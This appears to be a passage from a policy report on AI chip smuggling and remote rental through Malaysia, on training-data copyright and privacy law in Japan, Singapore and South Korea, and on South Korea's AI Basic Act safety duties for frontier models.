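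Malaysia acted under open American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to the country, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). The permit rule followed in July. Washington had leverage over Malaysia, which would probably not have adopted the rule alone. Data centres accounted for 43.9 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, so it had a lot to lose if the rule drove customers away.

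The permit covers chips leaving Malaysia, but importing them requires no licence, so officials have no matching list of what came in. Officials visit data centres, but the trade ministry describes these visits as regular monitoring and says that nobody should take one as clearing a company. On 10 November 2026 Zafrul's successor, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, sixteen months after the permit rule began, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that other enforcement agencies would join the review.

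It isn't clear that smuggling has fallen. The June and October seizures were together worth about US$25 million, less than 1 percent of the gap in the 2024–25 trade records. Customs may have missed most of the shipments, or smuggling may have shrunk by 2026. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China by all routes tripled from 2024 to 2025. It has no figure for 2026, but thinks the break-up of several large operations may have reduced smuggling.

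Smugglers can also change their route, so if Malaysia tightens its controls and its neighbours don't, China may receive nearly as many chips as before. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through Southeast Asia.

### Chips rented over the internet

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives held 4.8 petabytes of training data, which would take about six weeks to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The engineers planned to train AI models on rented Nvidia servers in Malaysia and take the models home. The Wall Street Journal first reported the trip. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* adds that the engineers' company had earlier rented through a Singaporean entity, then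 switched to a Malaysian one as Singapore tightened its checks. Malaysia's trade ministry looked into whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune (2025).

Few other cases are public in such detail, but the business is large. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could hold nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents if AI chips filled it as densely as Epoch AI expects at Stargate UAE, which is more than Epoch's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. The real number must be much smaller, because data centres also run online shopping, games and video, often on old equipment. Malaysia doesn't make data centres reveal who their users are, so outsiders can't make a much better estimate. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and limits their Chinese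 business to 49 percent of the services they offer.

People cannot always tell from a finished model whether its developer rented or smuggled the chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers found signs that developers had used restricted Blackwell chips for Chinese models. Such signs can show which type of chip was used, but not which country it was in.

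In April 2026, Epoch AI said that renting computing to Chinese developers was generally legal under American rules if the customer wasn't on a sanctions list and the work wasn't for a forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, changed this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

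"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A frontier training run needs far more chips than that working together, so it would exceed the limit almost wherever it took place. Running a finished model is easier to split up, so a Chinese company could perhaps serve its users from many small, unconnected data centres without any of them needing a licence.

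Under the rule, the bureau will judge each application separately rather than ban renting outright, and it exempts systems that recommend products or videos. The same chips can run those systems and train language models, so someone will have to check how they are used. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If they don't, they face "future export restrictions", which matter most to operators planning to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster also notes that the bureau now makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so past business may be a risk for them too.

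The same rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. American companies can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter files reports. The bureau is also considering penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions and a worse status under American export rules. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). In Malaysia, bankers had told Teoh before the rule came out that about half of financing deals for new data centres had stalled.

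Both countries faced these controls despite their own enforcement. Malaysia had a permit rule and had recently made two seizures, and Singapore had prosecuted people, but Washington still put both on its list of risky destinations. Days earlier, reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a senior figure at Megaspeed had caused an uproar in Washington. The timing suggests that politics there mattered at least as much as anything the two governments had done.

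### Would a larger American lead make AI safer?

If Singapore and Malaysia closed both routes, Chinese developers would have less compute. Whether that would lower the chance of a catastrophe depends on how much they need foreign chips, how fast China could replace them, and what American developers would do with a longer lead.

Chinese developers have relied heavily on foreign chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China had used Chinese chips for training. The others did not necessarily use smuggled chips, since China had also imported many legally. But Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025.

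Without that smuggled third, China would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million. By a rough calculation, it would need about seven months to make up the difference if its stock doubled every year, a rate assumed here for illustration. The chips that may have passed through Malaysia, valued at the manufacturers' prices, would account for only five to seven weeks. Rented servers would add to this, but nobody knows by how much. Seven months might be enough for a serious programme of safety tests. Stopping the Malaysian traffic would gain very little time unless other countries also acted.

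Supporters of strict enforcement argue that the leader can use the time it gains to be careful. American developers would then have to slow down when they were ahead, but they also compete with one another, and a Chinese developer's shortage of chips does not reduce the competition between OpenAI and Google. There is little evidence for this part of the argument, as it is hard to find a case of an American developer delaying a model because it felt comfortably ahead of China.

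The Bureau of Industry and Security argues more directly that China could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyber-espionage, so denying it compute would reduce these dangers even if no American developer slowed down. This argument is more convincing for future models, because taking chips away from a developer now does not reduce the risk from Chinese models whose weights are already public, such as GLM 5.3.

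Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chips, after which Washington could no longer restrict its supply. There is some evidence for this. The United States restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. Apparently Beijing was willing to accept less compute to help its own chip industry. But it had been subsidising that industry long before the American controls began, and would probably have continued without them.

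So far the push hasn't produced enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Other American export controls are the main obstacle to its expansion. While they remain effective, refusing to rent Nvidia chips to Chinese developers may increase demand for Huawei's chips without increasing supply much. The critics' argument would be much stronger if those controls failed.

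Critics also fear that controls intensify the race. A government that believes its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind may hurry its developers, tolerate weaker testing and distrust any offer to slow down together. Smuggling grew after Washington tightened its rules, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to the stronger incentive to smuggle. The growth shows that Chinese buyers were determined to get chips, but not that Chinese developers tested their models less carefully. Evidence of weaker testing would have to come from inside the companies, such as a record of a developer dropping a safety test to make up for lost time.

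American policy doesn't fully follow either argument. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 directly to China. Ten months later, it restricted chip rental in Malaysia. A Chinese developer with a licensed supplier might now find it simpler to own an H200 in China than to rent a large number of them in Malaysia.

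This could make Chinese AI harder to monitor. The owner of a rented chip can switch it off, and the host government can ask who is using it, but neither is possible once a chip has been smuggled into China. If the November rule ends most renting, some customers will presumably move to smuggled or Huawei chips. Before then, Malaysia could require its data centres to identify their largest users and report very large training runs, whether the customer is Chinese or American. Such records would help anyone trying to verify a future agreement to limit training. Washington could demand the same information as a condition of the licences that data centres must now seek, but its requirement alone would probably cover only Chinese customers.

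## Copyright and privacy law: Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Developers need data as well as chips, and copying a work into a training set can infringe copyright even if nobody outside the company sees the copy. Japan and Singapore have passed exceptions that allow most of this copying, while South Korea has left the question to its courts. These laws would affect catastrophic risk if they drew frontier training to Asia or let developers build more capable models sooner.

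### What the copyright exceptions allow

Japan passed the world's first text and data mining exception in 2009, according to *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024). The current version, Article 30-4, dates from 2018. It lets people use a work "in any way" if their purpose is not to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" or to let someone else enjoy them (*Copyright Act*, 1970, unofficial English translation by Japanese Law Translation). Reading a novel counts as enjoying it in this sense, but using a program to extract statistics about its wording does not. The exception covers commercial training, and copyright owners can't opt out. It doesn't require the developer to obtain the work lawfully, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide written by Japanese lawyers. But a developer that knowingly collects data from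 a pirate site is more likely to be liable if its model's output later infringes copyright.

A developer fails the purpose test if it also wants the model to reproduce the works. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on this in March 2024, after receiving almost 25,000 public comments. The guidance gives the example of a developer that further trains an existing model on certain works so that the model will output parts of them. If a model often copies its training data, that may suggest the developer intended it to. Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee that wrote the guidance, objected that an early draft would force companies to prevent frequent copying just to be safe. The subcommittee then changed the text so that copying must be "remarkably" frequent to suggest intent.

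Article 30-4 also doesn't apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The clearest case is copying a database that its owner already sells for data analysis. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers copying ordinary news articles on the open web. The Japanese newspaper groups Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei have sued the American AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo, accusing it of using paywalled articles and ignoring robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Their cases may settle some of this disagreement.

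In August 2026 the Japanese government added a voluntary code asking developers to describe their training data and respect paywalls and robots.txt, or explain why they don't. *Japan's AI copyright bargain* (Sekiguchi, 2026) describes the wider strategy as keeping the permissive copyright rule while making secretive uses of AI harder to defend.

Singapore's exception, in force since 2021, also covers commercial training, but only if the developer had lawful access to the work. A developer that gets round a paywall isn't protected. Copyright owners can't use a contract to forbid analysis the exception allows. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) gives the example of a publisher whose terms allow only non-commercial analysis. That restriction is void, and the publisher can't escape the rule by choosing another country's law for the contract.

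The publisher can still use a contract to control access, for example by banning users from the non-public parts of its website. The academy admits that access and copying are hard to separate online, since a crawler that can't reach a page can't copy it either. It also doubts that breaking a contract makes access "unlawful" under the present wording, and it recommends an amendment to say so. Technology companies also asked for permission to bypass technical barriers, but the government refused, partly to encourage a market in licences for training data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

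South Korea had no exception of this kind in 2025. Its courts instead apply a general fair use clause, much like the American one, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the developer took, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers therefore can't be sure their copying is legal until a court rules. In January 2025 three broadcasters sued Naver, a South Korean internet company, for training its models on their news. That December the government's AI strategy committee proposed letting developers use works first and pay for them later, which creators' groups opposed.

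### Japan's new rules on personal data

Japanese companies can generally collect and use personal information without consent, as long as they tell people what it is for. But they usually need consent to pass it to another company, so a developer that wanted to match records from several hospitals would need permission from every patient.

In July 2026 Japan's parliament created an exception for "statistical creation", which includes using personal information as AI training data. The recipient can use the information only for the purpose the parties have disclosed and can't pass it on, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). Draft rules would make the parties to each deal publish a web page naming them both, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent*. If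 a company breaks the rules for money, and the breach does significant harm and affects more than 1,000 people, the regulator can take a sum corresponding to what the company received.

The exception may not take effect until July 2028, so it can't have affected today's models. The government is also tightening control of some of the same information. In October 2026, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported a plan to make holders of large datasets notify the state before they pass on sensitive personal data such as medical histories. Officials fear that hostile foreigners could use AI to exploit such data.

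### Whether these laws attract frontier training

Japan's copyright exception was in place long before ChatGPT, so it has had time to attract developers. But Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models for 2025 includes five from South Korea and none from Japan or Singapore. This is a rough test, since many of the models counted are below the frontier. Still, if permissive copyright law strongly attracted developers, South Korea should not be ahead of both. No frontier developer is known to have moved a training run to Japan or Singapore because of copyright.

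One obstacle is that copyright law is territorial. The Singapore Academy of Law concludes that Singapore's exception probably covers only copying done there. It would therefore not protect a company that trains in Texas. A developer also cannot easily assemble a dataset in Singapore and hand it to a separate company abroad, because the exception allows sharing copies only to verify results or collaborate on research. Japan allows developers to pass datasets to others, but an American company that copied one onto its own servers would still be subject to American law.

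A developer could instead train in Japan and take only the weights abroad. According to Chambers, Japanese lawyers don't usually regard weights as copies of the training data. European courts have disagreed. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. A developer that trained a model lawfully in Tokyo could therefore be sued over it in Germany. Singapore's exception also doesn't protect a developer whose model produces infringing output.

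Copyright law doesn't seem to have drawn OpenAI to Japan, although Ueno was already calling the country a "machine-learning paradise" in 2017. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024 to serve customers, citing the country's technology, culture of service and openness to innovation. It apparently cared a great deal about copyright but wanted permission to train in the United States. In March 2025 it urged the US government to protect training as fair use, warning that America could otherwise lose the AI race to China.

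American courts have since given developers much of what they wanted. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use and that it could buy printed books and scan them, but that it had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought many future plaintiffs could win with better evidence. Earlier, in February 2025, a court rejected fair use for a company that had used another company's legal summaries to build a rival search tool. All three rulings came from trial judges and don't bind other courts.

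Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books gives some idea of what Japanese law might be worth. Article 30-4 has no lawful-access condition, so it might have excused the downloads Anthropic made for training, though perhaps not a library it kept for other purposes. The settlement is only about 4 percent of the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI expects the full Stargate UAE cluster to cost, and a developer choosing a site for such a cluster would probably care more about electricity, chips and speed of construction. Without the settlement, however, Anthropic's damages could have reached more than $70 billion, because American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement and the claims covered roughly 480,000 books. If American courts began awarding such sums for training itself, Japan would look much more attractive.

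The laws could also have an indirect effect if American judges treated developers leniently for fear that they would leave. The judge in Meta's case was not persuaded by a related argument, that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the books were as valuable as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

A developer that moved its training to Japan could use pirated or paywalled works that it might have to buy in the United States. But it can already copy most of the open web in the United States and scan books it has bought, so the move would mostly make data cheaper rather than provide new data. Nobody has publicly measured how much a copyright exception adds to a frontier model's abilities, and the example of OLMo suggests that more data may add little. A small gain in capability would add to catastrophic risk only if it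 helped with something dangerous, or if it made a dangerous model arrive before safety researchers were ready for it.

The copyright exceptions may also help with safety. Japan applies the same purpose test to copying works for safety testing, and the Singapore Academy of Law suggests developers could use the country's exception to stop models from repeating their training data. This benefit is probably small too, since few dangerous-capability tests depend on copying a protected novel or film.

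### Three disputes with developers

Permissive laws benefit developers without requiring anything in return. Authorities that threaten to withdraw something developers already have, such as access to data, have got more visible results. In the earliest well-known case, in March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data, told people too little about it and didn't check users' ages.

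OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. It then published more about how it used data, added an age check for Italians, and gave people across Europe a form to object to training on their information. Three days before the service returned, it also let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training by switching off their chat history. This change had the widest reach, but OpenAI might have made it without the Italian order, because companies worried about their secrets also wanted it. The Italian authority did not make OpenAI retrain its models.

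South Korea's privacy regulator confronted DeepSeek in early 2025, just after the Chinese company's R1 model became popular. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and, on the regulator's advice, withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February. The regulator found that the company had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse training on their prompts. The app returned on 28 April.

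People who already had the DeepSeek app could use it the whole time, and anyone could use the website. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so a Korean company could run the model on its own servers. The regulator made Koreans' conversations somewhat safer but could not change what R1 was able to do. It acted under privacy law because the AI Basic Act, which places safety duties on the largest models, did not take effect until 2026.

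Japan's dispute with OpenAI began after the company released Sora 2, a tool that makes short videos from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Users soon made many videos of anime characters. Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said on television that the government wanted OpenAI to get owners' approval before using their characters, to pay them, and to delete videos at their request, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Japan never blocked the service. Its main threat was an investigation under its new AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties.

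It is hard to give Japan much credit for what followed, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 4 October to deal with the copyright complaints, two days before the Cabinet Office's request. American studios were complaining too. At that stage OpenAI still expected owners to opt out, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2 after AI-generated anime videos spark copyright concerns*. The Japanese government probably added to the pressure to give owners more control, but OpenAI already had strong reasons to give way to Hollywood.

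A group representing Studio Ghibli, Bandai Namco and other Japanese companies went further than the government and asked OpenAI to stop training on their works. The group argued in its letter that Japanese law requires prior permission, according to eWeek's *Japan's Top Studios Challenge OpenAI's Sora 2*. This claim is hard to reconcile with Article 30-4, unless OpenAI trained the model partly to reproduce the characters or unreasonably harmed their owners. If the training took place in the United States, a Japanese court might not apply Japanese law to it. OpenAI didn't publicly agree to retrain Sora 2.

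The evidence of leverage is stronger for Italy and South Korea, because developers that had lost users there made specific changes and then regained those users. But the developers changed their notices, settings and handling of users' data, not their models. Privacy regulators also have no legal power to require a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. If a government did have that power, blocking ChatGPT in Italy for a few weeks might be enough to make OpenAI run an inexpensive test. OpenAI would be much less likely to delay a major release worldwide for the sake of one such market.

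### Data as a bargaining asset

Japan is in a weak position to charge for its published works, since Article 30-4 already lets developers in Japan train on them without paying. A country may be better able to charge for data that its companies and hospitals keep private. Leicht's *When Should Nations Sell Their Data?* makes this case for countries such as Singapore and Britain, whose economies depend on skilled office work. Their banks and consultancies hold records of how people do particular jobs, such as written procedures, recordings of staff and finished spreadsheets. Developers can use these records to build practice tasks that a model attempts repeatedly, earning a reward when it succeeds.

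Leicht thinks the state would have to coordinate the sale. If one bank sells its records, a developer has less reason to pay the next bank for similar ones, so each bank has an incentive to sell first. A country with a strict privacy law could keep the law and allow only the sales it wanted. By that reasoning, Japan's new consent exception may be a mistake, because it lets companies make their own deals before the government has asked for anything in return.

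Factories may have even rarer data. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes physical and industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers, because their manufacturing and operational data still count there. Web crawlers can't find records of how a robot arm failed on a Korean production line. Decades of medical records for a whole population are just as hard to reproduce, and one country may hold most of the recordings of a language with few speakers. The 2026 interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists exclusive training data alongside ASML's chipmaking machines as assets that become more valuable as AI does.

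Leicht also gives most of the reasons this leverage may be weak. General models may become good enough not to need the special data. Developers may find poorer data elsewhere, generate synthetic data with a model or a simulation, or buy from a rival country with a similar economy. They can also hire bankers or doctors anywhere to write examples for them. Timing is a further problem for governments, since selling too early brings a low price and waiting too long may leave them without a buyer. Kenya has so far only drafted a policy for treating data as a national resource. The Atlantic Council's *Kenya wants to monetize its data. But at what cost?* calls the policy an ambitious test of whether countries can gain leverage this way.

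The comparison with ASML also overstates the leverage that data gives a seller. A chipmaker that wants to expand has to buy more machines from ASML, so the Netherlands can block the next order. Once a developer has copied a dataset and trained on it, the seller can't take back what the model learned. The seller keeps some leverage if the data soon go out of date, as factory data might, but much less if it has sold fifty years of medical records.

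A government could in theory ask for a safety commitment instead of money in exchange for data. Singapore, for example, might open its hospital records to a developer on condition that independent experts test the developer's next frontier model before release. No government is known to have made such a deal. Leicht suggests spending the proceeds from data on education and computing power, or taking a stake in the AI agents that the data helped to build. The developer could also refuse and still release its main model on schedule, losing very little, perhaps a better medical product.

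Copyright and privacy law mostly don't cover the data that matter most for catastrophic risk. Results that show which mutations help a virus spread could make a model more useful to someone building a biological weapon. Copyright protects how a scientist writes up such results, but not the facts themselves, and privacy law covers data about patients, not data about viruses. Even if Japan and Singapore reversed every permissive rule described here, a developer could still train on those facts once someone had published them. To keep the facts out of models, governments would need biosecurity rules on who can see the results, and laboratories in other countries would have to follow similar rules.

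## South Korea: legal safety duties for the largest models

South Korea is one of the few middle powers whose law imposes safety duties for frontier models as well as for the data that go into them. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a company that provides one of the largest models must assess and reduce the model's risks and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025, and California's law on frontier models since 1 January 2026, although officials described South Korea's rules as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

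The Act bears on catastrophic risk more directly than copyright or privacy law does, because anyone honestly assessing a frontier model would have to consider whether it could help someone make a weapon. So far there is no public sign that the Act has led a developer to run a new test or change a model.

### Which models the law covers

The safety duties apply only to AI systems that meet all three conditions in a government decree, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026). The system must have been trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, use the most advanced AI technology, and be likely to have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

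The figure of 10²⁶, which the ministry chose partly to match American rules, is the total number of operations used in all of a model's training. Some accounts, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, wrongly describe it as a speed in operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a speed of 10²⁶ would require 100 billion of them, about 5,000 times the world's total compute in May 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach a total of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

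Draft guidelines from September 2025 let developers calculate a model's total training compute from a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate or hardware records, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the American law firm Baker Botts. A common theoretical estimate is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek has reported that V3, the model from which it built R1, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

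6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Training V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold compute, and turning V3 into R1 took little extra training. So even if the law had been in force when South Korea's privacy regulator confronted DeepSeek in early 2025, the Act's safety duties would not have covered R1.

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold may miss a growing number of dangerous models. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds "blunt" and favors rules based on performance. But a compute threshold has the practical advantage that a developer can tell before training starts whether a model will cross it, while the model's abilities can't be tested until it exists.

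The other two conditions are vaguer. A model might stop counting as "most advanced" once competitors overtake it, even though it could still help a criminal just as much. A developer could also argue that its safeguards make serious harm unlikely, and so avoid the assessment that would show whether those safeguards work.

### What a covered developer has to do

Article 32 of the Act requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and to set up a system for managing them. The developer must then submit the results to the science minister, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. Under the ministry's 2025 draft, developers would have three months to file after confirming that a model was covered, one month to report a major change or a new risk, and seven days to report a serious incident. They would also have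 to file again every year.

On that timetable, a developer could release a model before reporting on it, without the ministry's approval or a test by anyone outside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a stricter system, with outside evaluation each time AI reaches a given level of ability. *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) finds some common ground between the two, since both add safety duties once AI passes a certain threshold. Under the Korean Act, however, developers assess their own models.

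The Act also has rules on protecting users, but these apply to a separate category called "high-impact" AI. Providers of these systems must plan how to protect users, explain the system's results and let humans supervise it, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Whether a system is high-impact depends on its use. The fields listed in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, include drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring and loans, but not biological research or hacking. A third set of rules requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label what it produces.

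All of this applies to foreign companies if their AI affects South Korea's market or users, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains, so a company can't avoid the Act by moving its servers abroad. Foreign services such as Netflix and Meta have used that tactic before, moving many of their servers to neighbouring countries when South Korea's network fees favoured domestic companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *South Korea may regret being first with new AI law*.

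A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year

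These dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The representative files the safety results with the ministry, so officials have someone in the country to contact when a report is missing.

### The fines and their suspension

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. If a developer neglected its safety duties, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem and could fine it only if it ignored the order, according to Jie. Breaking the safety rules carries no criminal penalties.

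The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. A company that barely passed the first revenue test would earn that in about 16 minutes, and OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, would have earned it in under a minute. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which for OpenAI would have been about $390 million, or 19,000 times the Korean maximum. Thorough tests for dangerous abilities could easily cost more than $20,300, so a company that cared only about money would save by paying the Korean fine instead of testing.

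Large companies usually obey the law for reasons other than fines. Their customers and investors expect it, and a public order from the ministry would be embarrassing. The ministry can also order a company to suspend its activities, and a developer that obeyed might lose its Korean users for a while. This happened to DeepSeek in 2025, without any fine. But a developer that defied a suspension order under the AI Basic Act would still face a penalty of 30 million won.

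The ministry isn't fining anyone for now. It has promised a grace period until at least January 2027, during which it will investigate companies only in exceptional cases such as loss of life or serious violations of human rights. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* points out that the ministry's own documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". But Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves, so developers have been legally required to comply since January 2026.

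The detailed rules have also been slow to arrive. The ministry published drafts of two notices and five guidelines in September 2025, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) by Bae, Kim & Lee, another Seoul law firm. Guidelines aren't binding, so the notice on Article 32 matters most to frontier developers. It was still a draft in late August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that on 16 November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said it was still unclear who had to carry out which duties. Kang also said that South Korea lacked good procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

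### Following Grok 4 through the law

According to Asia Business Daily, the government said in September 2025 that no model, Korean or foreign, met the standard, but that it expected some to do so soon. In January 2026, when the Act took effect, it still said that none did. The ministry does not appear to have named a covered model since then, and no developer is publicly known to have filed safety results.

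The government's position that no model qualifies appears to conflict with outside estimates of training compute. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is one of the few frontier models with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the Korean threshold, months before the government repeated its position. If the largest training runs have kept growing four- to fivefold each year, the largest models of late 2026 are well past 10²⁷ operations.

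The ministry may have left Grok 4 out because xAI hasn't published its own total and officials were unwilling to rely on an outsider's estimate. The ministry may also have thought that Grok 4 failed one of the other two conditions, though it is hard to see how, since the model was among the most capable in the world in mid-2025 and a chatbot with millions of users can affect people's safety and rights. Or officials may have wanted to avoid a dispute with an American company during the Act's first week.

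If the ministry did decide Grok 4 was covered, xAI would have to assess how the model could cause serious harm, for example by helping a user grow a pathogen or attack a power grid. It would then have to reduce those risks, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain questions, and set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents. Under the draft notice, it would have three months to send the ministry its results. If xAI had no Korean office and met one of the three tests, its local representative would file the results.

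If xAI sent nothing, the ministry would probably only remind it until the grace period ended. After that, the ministry could investigate, order xAI to file and, if xAI still refused, impose the fine. If xAI sent a thin report saying the risks were low, officials would need to know enough about frontier models to challenge it. The Act provides a legal basis for a Korean AI safety institute, which could help them, but xAI would still know far more about Grok 4 than the institute.

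The Act would also be hard to apply if a Korean company offered a service built on Grok 4. The company cannot change how xAI trained the model, and xAI may not know how the company is using it. Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act distinguishes developers from businesses that use their AI but gives little detail on which duties fall on each. Duties meant to reduce catastrophic risk would do the most good if they fell on the developer, because only the developer can retrain the model or withhold it.

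### How Americans responded

The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, has treated the Act as manageable for exporters, calling it "flexible" and less prescriptive than the EU's law. The agency expects labelling to be the most immediate problem for foreign companies, and advises them to prepare notices in Korean and document how they manage risks.

Industry groups have asked for more concessions. CCIA (2025), which represents American technology companies, wanted the labelling duties to fall on businesses that deploy AI rather than on developers, which would have shifted work from CCIA's members to their customers. In August 2026 the software industry group BSA asked the ministry to postpone the Article 32 notice, arguing that the government should first finish revising the Act (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026).

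American lobbying alone does not explain the law's weakness. The cap on fines was already in the Act when parliament passed it in December 2024, and the ministry says the law is mainly meant to help South Korea's own AI industry grow. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, describes a rushed legislative process, with companies waiting for key guidelines. A revised decree in July 2026 dealt with public procurement, start-up funding and research institutes, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The government evidently finished the rules that help companies before those on how frontier developers should report their risks.

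### South Korea among twenty jurisdictions

The Korean law is weak, but it goes further than most. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of nineteen middle powers and the EU by searching official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in June and July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They accepted only official texts and consulted an outside expert on their findings for each jurisdiction. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing the search. They excluded defence and national security rules, court rulings and most voluntary promises by companies.

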